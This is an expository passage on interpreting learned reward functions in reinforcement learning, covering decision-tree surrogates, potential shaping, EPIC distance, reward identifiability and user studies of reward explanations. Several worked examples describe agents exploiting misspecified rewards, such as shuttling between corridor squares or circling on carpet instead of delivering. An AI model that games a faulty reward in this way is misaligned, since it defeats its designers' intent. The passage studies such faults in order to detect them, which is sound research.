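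Active sampling doesn't solve the problem of choosing a distribution. The new inputs resemble the old ones, so if the robot never breaks a vase in the original data, the program is unlikely to generate a breakage. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, their tree approaches the one the same step-by-step procedure would grow from unlimited data. That tree need not match the black box closely, and its importances still depend on the distribution. Even with unlimited data, the tree would rank delivery first if the data had the proportions of one of the robot's two samples, and the vase first if it had those of the other.

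Class weights deal with the proportions directly. If the engineer gives each of the three reward levels the same total weight, delivery and the vase both get an importance of 0.50 in either sample. The tree with only a delivery test scores 67% instead of 98%, which makes it much harder to accept. In the first sample, however, each broken vase counts 45 times as much as an uneventful move, so one mislabelled transition could distort the tree. The weights also reduce the influence of the uneventful moves, where the error of 0.02 was.

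A simpler remedy is to report the errors separately for each reward level. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes computing fidelity per class when some classes are rare. The delivery-only tree is right about all 90 uneventful moves, all 8 deliveries and neither of the 2 broken vases, so its failure on vases is easy to see. A good result for a rare level is less informative, because a tree that was right about only half of all breakages would still get both of these right one time in four. For small errors, the engineer should also report the average difference at each level and compare it with the largest error that the discount factor allows.

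None of these remedies accounts for which states an agent will visit. Lobel and Parr write the value of a policy as a sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by the discounted chance of being there. The error in a policy's value is therefore the sum of the reward errors, with the same weights. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses a similar weighting for errors in a simulator's transitions. An error in a state that the agent never visits has no effect on the policy's value. If a robot waits forever in one state with γ at 0.99, the error in that state's reward is multiplied by 100.

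This suggests training one agent on the reward function and another on the tree, then comparing the rewards that the function and the tree assign to everything either agent does. By Lobel and Parr's argument, if each agent has found the best policy for the reward it was trained on, the tree-trained agent earns less of the original reward than the other agent by at most the sum of the tree's errors in valuing the two policies. In the waiting example, the tree values the delivering agent correctly but overvalues the waiting agent by 2.0, so the comparison reveals the fault.

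The agent trained on the original reward also matters, because it may reach states that no sample covered. In Tien and colleagues' experiment, for example, a simulated arm learned to spin at unusual speeds. But training this agent requires the reinforcement learning that a surrogate was supposed to let the engineer avoid. Training may also fail to find the best policy, and she would have to repeat the comparison for each new environment.

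### The argument against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models from the start to avoid this problem. She reasons that nobody would need the black box if an explanation matched it perfectly. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Anyone looking for a fault then has to check two models instead of one.

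Rudin adds that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it. She would call such surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

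Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured the same kind of gap between language models to see whether one could stand in for another. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages and removed one sentence at a time to see how the answers shifted. They scored each answer by how strongly the model favoured yes over no. For a typical pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 between these scores and 0.45 between the effects of removing sentences. Much of the 0.72 came from agreement on yes or no, and on questions that both models answered correctly, the correlation was higher for the effects of removing sentences. Language models are very different from decision trees, but the same test would suit a reward surrogate. The engineer could change one feature of a transition and check whether the tree's output and the original reward change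 by the same amount.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. She reports that there is often little difference when the features are meaningful, and that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that a readable model was modestly less accurate on its own data. The black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, against 90.0% for the readable model. Predictors built from explanations of the black box lost little of its accuracy, so the researchers consider a black box with explanations a reasonable choice. However, they measure overall accuracy, which can be high even for a tree that ignores the vase.

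The earlier results for readable rewards suggest that Rudin's advice suits rewards based on a few named quantities better than rewards based on images. An engineer who has fitted a tree can partly test the advice by training one agent on the tree and another on the network. If the agent trained on the tree earns about as much of the original reward as the other, she has good reason to replace the network with the tree. If it earns much less, either training failed or the tree did not describe the reward well enough.

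## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

If the engineer's tree matches the reward model exactly on every transition an agent could make, she knows what the agent earns for each move. She can still misjudge what it will do, because rewards that look quite different can lead to the same best policy.

### Potential shaping in a corridor

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, described a way to change almost every reward in an MDP without changing its optimal policies. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number. The new reward is:

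R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The potential can be any bounded function of the state, as long as it is 0 in states that end the episode.

A robot starts in the first square of a four-square corridor. It gets a reward of 1 for entering the last square, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The discount factor is 0.9. The potential of each square is minus its distance to the last square, so the potentials along the corridor are −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first move to the right then earns 0 + 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2.

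| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First square to second | 0 | 1.2 |
| Second to third | 0 | 1.1 |
| Third to last | 1 | 2.0 |
| Second back to first | 0 | −0.7 |
| Third back to second | 0 | −0.8 |

A robot that walks straight to the last square has a return of 0.9² = 0.81 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, its return is 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 3.81, which is 3 more. Every other policy also gains exactly 3, so the order of the policies stays the same. For example, if the robot goes back to the first square once along the way, its return rises from 0.66 to 3.66. If it shuttles between the first two squares forever, its return rises from 0 to 3.

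The gain is constant because all the shaping terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so can't be affected by the policy. The first move adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. The same happens at each later step. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that no other change except multiplying all rewards by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment.

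Suppose the engineer fits a classification tree to each reward, using the five moves in the table and the labels "positive", "zero" and "negative". Her features are whether the robot moved right and whether it entered the last square. For the original reward, the tree tests only whether the robot entered the last square, so that feature gets an importance of 1. For the shaped reward, it tests only whether the robot moved right. Both trees classify every move correctly. The first suggests that the robot values arriving and the second that it values progress, though the optimal robot does the same thing under both rewards. A regression tree doesn't remove the difference, since on the shaped rewards it gives direction an importance of 0.92 and arrival 0.08.

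The explanation can even suggest the opposite of the best policy. If the potential is plus the distance, moves to the right earn −1.2, −1.1 and 0, and moves back earn 0.7 and 0.8. A tree that fits this reward perfectly would show that it penalises progress, but the best policy is still to walk straight to the last square.

Rewards for progress can change the optimal behaviour. Suppose the penalty for going from the second square back to the first is −0.2 instead of −0.7. The labels don't show this change, as with the robot that drove in circles. But shuttling between the first two squares is now worth (1.2 − 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 5.37, more than the 3.81 for walking to the end, so the optimal robot never reaches the end. Ng, Harada and Russell trace some well-known failures of hand-added progress rewards to rewards that don't come from a potential. The engineer needs the exact amounts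 to tell the harmless case from the harmful one.

### Searching for a simpler equivalent

Jenner and Gleave propose using this freedom to help the reader. Before showing anyone a reward r, their program looks through all the rewards r̂ that differ from it only by potential shaping, and picks the easiest to read:

r′ = argmin J(r̂), over all r̂ equivalent to r

The cost J is lower for rewards that are easier to read. A small neural network or a table represents the potential, and the program adjusts it by gradient descent. Like Russell and Santos's method, this approach needs only the outputs of the original reward function, but the reward it produces keeps the same optimal policies.

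Jenner and Gleave tried two kinds of cost function. The first favours sparse rewards, where most transitions earn about 0, so people can concentrate on the rest. It is the average of |r|, or of log(1 + |r|), over a set of transitions. The second favours smooth rewards, so people can follow a trend, and applies the same functions to the difference between consecutive rewards.

Over the five moves in the corridor, the average of |r| is 1.16 for the shaped reward and 0.2 for the original, so the search would remove the shaping. It would then continue past the original to a reward with an even lower average. With potentials of 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0, every move to the right earns 0 and the two moves back earn −0.17 and −0.19. The average is then 0.07, the lowest that any potential can achieve. This "simplest" reward penalises retreat and gives no reward for arriving, even though the designer wanted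 the robot to arrive. The example supports Jenner and Gleave's recommendation to run several cost functions and show people all the results.

On their own larger grid, of 10 by 10 squares, the search did recover the designer's rule. In one task, the reward was 1 on a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere. They disguised it with potentials based on the distance to the goal, on the negative of that distance, and on random numbers. In each case, the search found something close to the original. It also recovered a non-sparse reward for following a diagonal path.

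Learned rewards were much harder to simplify. On the same grid, a reward model trained on synthetic comparisons still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal tended to be somewhat easier to see. A model trained by adversarial IRL was even further from the true reward, and shaping could not remove the difference.

In mountain car, the task with the underpowered car, they plotted the rewards from two learned models over five expert episodes. One model was trained on comparisons based on the true reward, and the other on comparisons based on a shaped version, to imitate people who already give credit for progress. The search made both plots much simpler, especially the second, but some noise remained. There was no such noise when they started from hand-shaped versions of the true reward, so they conclude that it probably reflects real errors in the learned model. If so, the method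 also helps an engineer separate differences that can't affect the best policy from those that might.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove the effect of shaping in a different way. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

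S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. If shaping raises the potential of s, then R(s, a, s′) falls and −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the standard form doesn't change. The other terms cancel the effects of changing the potential of s′ and of adding a constant to every reward.

In the corridor, suppose the original reward is 1 for any transition that ends in the last square, including impossible jumps, and that all four squares are equally likely. The original and shaped rewards then have the same standard form, which is 0.75 for any transition that ends in the last square and −0.25 for every other transition.

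The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of either reward. It is 0 for the two corridor rewards, although the correlation between their raw values on the five moves is only 0.65.

A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that if one agent is optimal for R and another for a different reward, the second earns less of R by at most:

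16K × ‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × the EPIC distance

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards, and K is at least 1 and grows if the agents make transitions that are rare in the chosen set. With γ at 0.9, the multiplier is at least 160 times the size of the rewards, so the bound guarantees little unless the distance is very small. But the bound is for the worst case, and in the experiments the distance did predict the performance of trained agents. A large distance does not by itself mean that agents will perform differently. In TwoGoals, for example, agents did almost equally well with two rewards whose values differed.

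The main difficulty is that EPIC compares two rewards, and the engineer usually has only one. Researchers can use it when they already know the correct reward. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses EPIC to compare rewards from CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with a known reward for reaching a goal. Gleave and colleagues accept that a known reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest training several reward models by different methods and looking for clusters, since a result that many methods reach is more likely to be right. An engineer could then examine one model and apply some of her conclusions to the rest of its cluster. But models trained on the same lopsided data can easily share a fault, and Jenner and Gleave point out that EPIC can't show whether any of the models is correct.

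The engineer does have a reference when she checks a surrogate, namely the reward model that her tree imitates. EPIC would suit this comparison better than plain accuracy if she wants to ignore differences due to shaping.

### What behaviour leaves undetermined

The same ambiguity arises when someone infers a reward from behaviour. An expert who walks straight down the corridor might have either of the rewards in the first table, or the one that penalises progress. The Gradient notes that even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because every policy is optimal under it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem degeneracy and deals with it by choosing a reward that separates the expert's policy from other policies as widely as possible. The chosen reward therefore partly reflects the rule for choosing among candidates, so an engineer shouldn't attribute all of it to the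 expert.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of data leave open, even with an unlimited supply:

| Data | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| The full set of optimal actions in each state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of someone who makes worse choices less often, by a known formula | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
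| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards for transitions that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | The rewards for impossible transitions |

Comparisons reveal more about the reward when people sometimes make mistakes, because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one clip is than the other. If people always picked the better clip, the learner would find out only which one was better. Measuring the difference this way requires people's mistakes to follow the assumed formula exactly, which Skalse and colleagues say is unlikely. The last row also explains why the noise in Jenner and Gleave's learned rewards is informative. The learner would have recovered the true reward with enough comparisons of the right kind, so the noise comes from limited data or imperfect training.

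The second row includes a change that can do serious harm. In the delivery robot's office, driving onto the vase's square breaks the vase one time in ten, for a reward of −1, so the average reward for the move is −0.1. Now suppose a learned reward gives +0.8 if the vase breaks and −0.2 if it survives. The average is still 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.1. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards, so we could not tell them apart by watching the robot in this office, however long we watched.

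In another office, the vase breaks half the time. Under the original reward, the direct route is worth 0.36 and the detour 0.66, so the robot should take the detour. Under the learned reward, the direct route is worth 1.08, so the robot takes it. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. If moving reward between an action's outcomes doesn't change the data, the learned reward can have any average value for every action whose outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action is the same for every outcome.

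A faithful tree would be very useful here, because the engineer could see the +0.8 for a broken vase, a fault that tests in the first office can't reveal, before the robot reached the second office. She must know where the robot will work to tell whether a strange explanation is a correct warning, as it is here, or a false alarm, as it was in the corridor.

### Learning from several tasks

Watching an expert in different environments can narrow the range of possible rewards. As in the SCIRL example, an expert's detour in the original office shows only that the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the reward for 1.71 deliveries. If the engineer also watches the expert in offices with sturdier vases, and the expert takes the detour when the risk of a breakage is 6% but the direct route when it is 5%, the penalty must be between 2.85 and 3.42 deliveries.

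*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) turns this idea into an algorithm. A person has a fixed, unknown reward between −1 and 1 for each state. The learner designs tasks by adding known rewards, and the person demonstrates the best behaviour for the combined reward. In each task, the person can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. Suppose the state's unknown reward is −0.3. With nothing added, the person leaves, so the unknown reward is at most 0. With 0.5 added, the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least −0.5. With 0.25 added, the person leaves again, so the unknown reward is between −0.5 and −0.25.

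Each task halves the range, and one task can test every state at once. Seven tasks are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01, apart from a constant added to every state's reward, which doesn't affect behaviour in this setting. But the method assumes that the person acts perfectly in tasks that may be quite artificial, since every state offers a choice between staying forever and leaving for good, which is hard to imagine in an office.

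A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify the reward, because the same task could come up every day. But it can learn to do familiar tasks well without identifying the reward. Amin and colleagues show that it can limit how often its behaviour falls short of what the person wanted by more than ε, the largest shortfall the person will accept. With d features, the number of such mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε).

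Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms and extends the basic limit. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study continuous states and actions and experts whose choices are partly random. They prove that behaviour in one environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for transitions that never occur. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the squared error in the part of the weights that behaviour determines falls in proportion to 1/n with n demonstrations, but more demonstrations cannot determine the rest.

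*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit such an expert:

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here πₜ(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a at time t in state s, and ν can be any function of the state and the time that is 0 at the final time. The expert's behaviour does not determine ν, so the learner has to choose it by some other criterion. That paper favours sparse or otherwise simple rewards, while *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a single least-squares solution.

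Economists often use outside knowledge to choose among these rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes their usual assumption, that the reward for one "anchor" action in each state is already known. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, whose price the researcher could look up. In the corridor, knowing that moving left always earns 0, even against the wall, would rule out every reward except the original. But an anchor with the wrong value would fit the behaviour just as well, so the data can't reveal the mistake. The lecture note also examines adversarial IRL, which is designed to separate reward from potential on its own. This can work only if the reward depends on the state alone and the environment meets further conditions.

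Other researchers aim for less than the exact reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that a reward will transfer if the environments it was learned from have sufficiently different transition probabilities, even when the reward remains partly unknown. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for rewards under which the players respond to each other in approximately the same way. These weaker aims may be enough if the engineer wants to predict behaviour, but they aren't enough if she wants to learn from the reward what the expert cares about.

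### Equivalent rewards can train different agents

These equivalences concern the best policy, which training doesn't always find. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the future reward for each action in each state and updates its estimates after every move. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on this learning as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates.

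In the corridor with the original reward, a robot whose estimates all start at 0 learns nothing until it happens to reach the last square. With the shaped reward, its first move to the right raises the estimate for that move, and its first move from the second square back to the first lowers the estimate for going back. If the potential is plus the distance, these early updates have the opposite signs. With only four squares, the robot will soon find the end anyway, but in a large environment the potential can save a great deal of time or waste it, depending on how well it is chosen. Wiewiora cites earlier results that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. Researchers still add shaping to speed up learning, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes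 it as a common way to guide agents through difficult tasks.

Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that this limits their method. An agent trained on the original reward may behave differently from one trained on the simplified reward, particularly when the task is hard to learn. An engineer who wants to know why a robot isn't learning should therefore look at the reward the robot trains on as well as the simplified one.

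The equivalence also depends on the discount factor. Suppose a colleague trains a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 on the shaped corridor rewards, which the designer calculated for 0.9. Walking straight to the last square is then worth 4.25, while shuttling between the first two squares is worth about 25.5, so a robot that follows the optimal policy never reaches the last square. With the original reward, walking straight is best under either discount factor. An engineer who had seen only a simplified version of the reward would have no reason to expect this problem.

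## Whether explanations help people find a wrong reward

The engineer in these examples always reads an explanation correctly and knows what the robot's reward should be. Real users may misread a tree, give up on a long list of features, or accept a strange rule because they can think of a reason for it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* that even a designer who writes a reward by hand has trouble telling whether it is correct. Studies with people are therefore needed to measure how much an explanation helps.

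Some of these studies test whether people understand a reward, by asking them to describe it or predict what an agent will do. Others report whether an explanation made people more confident. Neither measures whether people can find a fault, because a user can understand a reward perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong. For example, someone who learns that the delivery robot gets 0.2 for every move may not realize that this is a mistake.

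### What counts as understanding a reward

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, planned an experiment to compare six kinds of explanation for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The first three kinds in the table describe the reward itself, and the others show behaviour:

| Kind of explanation | What a user of the delivery robot might see |
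| --- | --- |
| Full reward | Every feature with its weight |
| Subset of features | Only the most important features and their weights |
| Abstraction | One weight for "damage", covering vases, doors and desks |
| Demonstrations | The best and the worst route |
| Policy summary | What the robot does in states where a wrong move is costly |
| Reward decomposition | The future reward that each move should bring from deliveries and from breakages |

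They also proposed four tests of understanding. In the free response test, users describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions, and researchers turn each answer into a list of features and of comparisons between their weights. The score is the number of items that appear in both the user's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. In the feature selection test, users pick the relevant features from a list that includes irrelevant ones and give them weights, and researchers score the answers in the same way. The preference test asks which of several courses of behaviour is best. In the demonstration test, users show what they think the robot should do under its reward, and their score is:

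1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here R(ξ*) is the reward for the best course of behaviour and R(ξ_H) is the reward for the user's.

These tests can give the same person very different scores. Suppose a user believes that the delivery robot is rewarded only for deliveries. She demonstrates the direct route, which is also the best route under the actual reward, so she scores 1 on the demonstration test. In the free response test, the correct list has three items: delivery, the vase, and the fact that delivery has the higher weight. She names only the first, so she scores 0.33. A second user knows about the vase but overestimates its penalty, and demonstrates the detour. The detour has an expected return of 0.656, compared with 0.72 for the direct route, so this user scores 0.91 on the demonstration test. The demonstration test therefore gives a higher score to the user who didn't know about the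 vase.

Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, found a similar division in participants' data. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, suggested that agreement between a person's reward and an agent's has two components: agreement about the features and their weights, and agreement about the best behaviour. Testing only whether people can predict an agent's behaviour may therefore be weak evidence of whether they would notice a wrong weight.

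Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of the reward to work better in simple settings and displays of behaviour to work better in complex ones. Experiments in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) varied the reward's complexity by changing the number of features. Participants understood rewards with more features less well and reported a higher workload. But showing them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity, and abstractions supported understanding better than the remaining kinds of explanation. Both of these describe the reward, so the results do not support the prediction about complex settings.

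This is encouraging for Russell and Santos's method, which also describes a reward through its features. However, a weighted sum is already readable, and its weights give participants an exact description of the reward. A tree fitted to a neural network only approximates the network, and the experiments did not test whether people notice where an approximation is wrong.

### Grouping features to reduce the workload

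Showing people all or nearly all of the reward increased their workload in the 2022 experiments. Abstractions reduced it when the reward was complex, but somebody first has to decide which features to group together. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, had a program choose the groups. It uses the information bottleneck method, which maximises:

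I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

X is the original set of features, Y is the reward, and Z is the simplified description. I(Y; Z) measures how many bits of information the description contains about the reward, and I(X; Z) measures how many it contains about the features. Raising β favours simpler descriptions. Sanneman and colleagues also measure distortion, the error when someone predicts the reward from the description.

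Suppose the delivery robot's reward depends on the floor it drives on: 0 for tiles, 0.2 for carpet, −1 for wet floor and −0.8 for loose cables. If the four surfaces are equally common, a full description takes 2 bits and has no error. A description with two groups, "safe" at 0.1 and "hazardous" at −0.9, takes 1 bit and has an average squared error of 0.01. A single group at −0.4 takes 0 bits but raises the error to 0.26, so two groups seem a good compromise.

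They also hide the fault. As in the earlier example of a robot that got 0.2 a move, the best policy is to circle on the carpet forever. The program merges carpet and tiles because the difference between them is small, but that difference determines what the robot does. Low distortion, like high fidelity, doesn't guarantee that an explanation keeps the important differences.

Sanneman and colleagues tested people in two settings, navigating a grid and collecting coloured samples. Some rewards varied smoothly and others had sudden jumps. Participants answered questions about the reward and the best behaviour, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire.

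In both settings, more complex descriptions were associated with a higher workload, and greater distortion with a poorer understanding of the reward's features. Distortion was related to understanding of the best behaviour only in the grid. The colour setting needed more complicated pictures to display the groups, and the researchers give this as a reason to take care over presentation. An engineer could use these results to choose how much detail to show, but the participants were learning a given reward and had no intended reward to compare it with.

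### Reward bars in a strategy game

A user can also learn about a reward by seeing what the agent expects to gain from each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into named types and train the agent to predict the future reward of each type separately. The total prediction for action a in state s is the sum over the types c:

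Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

At the start of the delivery robot's run, the direct route has an expected return of 0.81 from delivery and −0.09 from the risk to the vase. The detour has 0.66 from delivery and 0 from the vase. A bar chart of the differences (direct route minus detour) would show +0.15 for delivery and −0.09 for the vase, which explains why the robot prefers the direct route. If a faulty reward gave +5 for a broken vase, the vase's bar would be positive, and a user would almost certainly notice.

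Such a chart becomes hard to read when there are many types of reward, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also select a minimal explanation. They add up the chosen action's disadvantages and keep the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total. If an action had advantages of 5, 2 and 1 and disadvantages totaling 4, the explanation would keep only the advantage of 5. It would also list the fewest disadvantages needed to show why that advantage was necessary.

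In one case study, an agent in a grid kept walking into a wall beside a treasure. The bars showed that it also expected to collect gold elsewhere, although its policy would never reach that gold. The algorithm had learned each type of reward as if the agent could pursue that type alone. This diagnosis of a training problem is useful, but the people who made it had also built the system. The method also needs a reward that somebody has already divided into meaningful types, which a neural reward model that returns a single number doesn't provide.

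*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course on AI. In the game, an agent repeatedly chose which of four objects to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth also saw both.

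At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and its explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. Researchers scored the descriptions against four basic concepts, each worth 25%, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars was associated with better descriptions (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars.

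The predictions showed no such general benefit. Accuracy depended heavily on the situation and didn't improve over the session. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants wrongly predicted which object the agent would attack, though most of the 19 who were right had seen reward bars. At the tenth decision, everybody who had seen only reward bars was wrong, because they did not account for how much the agent attended to its own health.

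More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three of the decisions, people with both explanations were the least accurate, and people with neither were the most accurate. One participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often, with 17 timeouts compared to 10 in the other three groups combined.

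The agent also had a flaw the researchers hadn't introduced. It predicted large penalties for damaging allies, even for many actions that attacked enemies. It had learned these predictions with SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of the agent's behaviour during training, including random actions, some of which attacked allies. After training, the agent apparently attacked allies only when it had no alternative, but it still predicted the penalties.

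Eight participants pointed out this flaw, and all eight had seen reward bars. If about half the participants saw the bars and the bars made no difference, all eight would have seen them by chance only about one time in 300. These odds overstate the evidence, however, because Anderson and colleagues picked this result out of 18 categories of comment. The finding is still valuable because the agent's ordinary choices gave little sign of the flaw. Similarly, the delivery robot's choices in one office can hide a reward that will fail in another.

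About seven in eight of the people who saw the bars did not mention the flaw, although the evidence was on their screens. Nobody had asked them to look for flaws, and some may have noticed this one without writing it down. The flaw was in the agent's estimates of future scores rather than in the reward, since the game's scoring rules were correct.

### Counting the people who find a planted fault

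Researchers who already know the flaw can directly measure whether people find it. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) is the study closest to this design. It showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, an ordinary one and one that had overfitted to "hint pixels", which appeared on the screen as green dots.

The students watched the videos first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 21 of the 31 students (67.7%) named the ball as the most important thing on the screen for the overfitted agent. With the maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels. After seeing the maps, 58.1% said the ordinary agent had the more robust strategy. So some students recognised that the hint pixels were most important for the overfitted agent without concluding that its strategy was less robust.

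Every student saw the maps second, so the extra viewing may have helped as well. Green dots also stand out more than most faults would, and people asked to choose between two agents can guess that something may differ. Above all, the fault was in the agent's policy rather than in a reward function. None of the studies with participants described here put a fault in a reward function and counted how many people found it.

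Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give participants a written description of the delivery task and ask them to accept or reject several reward functions. Some would be correct, and others would give positive reward for breaking vases or for entering the desk's square without the parcel. One group would see a fitted tree, another saliency maps, and a third only a table of transitions and rewards.

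The correct rewards matter as much as the faulty ones, because people may reject a correct reward that looks odd. Suppose one reward in ten is faulty, and participants with an explanation reject 80% of faulty rewards but also 40% of correct ones. Out of 100 rewards, they would reject 8 faulty ones and 36 correct ones, so only 18% of their rejections would be justified. Some of the correct rewards should include potential shaping, which can make them look wrong.

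### A doctor inspects a learned reward

In a real task, the correct reward may be unknown. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to infer what intensive care doctors aim for when they treat low blood pressure. The data were records of 16,502 patients, divided into half-hour steps. At each step, the treatment fell into one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

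Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez adapted adversarial IRL to work from these records alone, since they couldn't try out treatments on patients. They learned one reward as an ordinary neural network and another in a more readable form. Doctors had said that they think of measurements in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure, so the readable reward divides each of five measurements into low, medium and high. It gives a reward to each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations, but the training favoured weights of zero, so only about 73 have a substantial reward.

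On new patients, a policy based on the readable reward chose the same treatment as the doctors 64.4% of the time, compared with 71.1% for one based on the neural reward. A policy that imitated the doctors, which was the starting point for both, matched them 73.7% of the time.

The researchers also fitted a decision tree with up to 243 leaves to the neural reward, much as Russell and Santos proposed. Its root mean squared error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. If rewards were spread evenly over that scale, always predicting 0 would give an error of about 0.58. The tree therefore matched the neural reward very poorly, which the researchers took as evidence that the reward was too irregular for simple rules. Reading the tree would have taught someone little about the reward, even if every rule in it looked medically sensible.

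They then showed the readable reward to one practising intensive care doctor, who agreed with its general trends. It favoured higher blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed were the goals of the treatment, and its limit for low urine output matched his own. Its lower limit for blood pressure, about 47, was below what he expected, but he could make sense of it because a doctor might act at 55 to avoid reaching 47.

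He disagreed with some of the intermediate rewards. In places, the reward penalised levels of creatinine, a measure of kidney function, more heavily than blood pressure. This made little sense to him because fluids and vasopressors have much less effect on creatinine than on blood pressure. When the researchers repeated the training, the highest and lowest rewards stayed consistent but the order of the intermediate ones changed, so the part he objected to was also the least stable.

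To make this objection, the doctor needed to know what the drugs can change. Knowing only that high creatinine is bad would have made the penalty look reasonable. Similarly, the delivery robot's engineer needs to know whether the robot can avoid wet floors in her office. If it can, a penalty for wet floors is harmless, but if every route is wet, the penalty may stop deliveries.

The doctor's explanation of the limit of 47 also shows how easily an expert can find a reason for a surprising result. His reason may well be right, but the researchers could not check it because nobody knew the doctors' true reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez report that seeing the reward helped to increase his confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. Because the study had only one reader and did not show him a deliberately wrong reward, we can't tell whether one would have made him equally confident.

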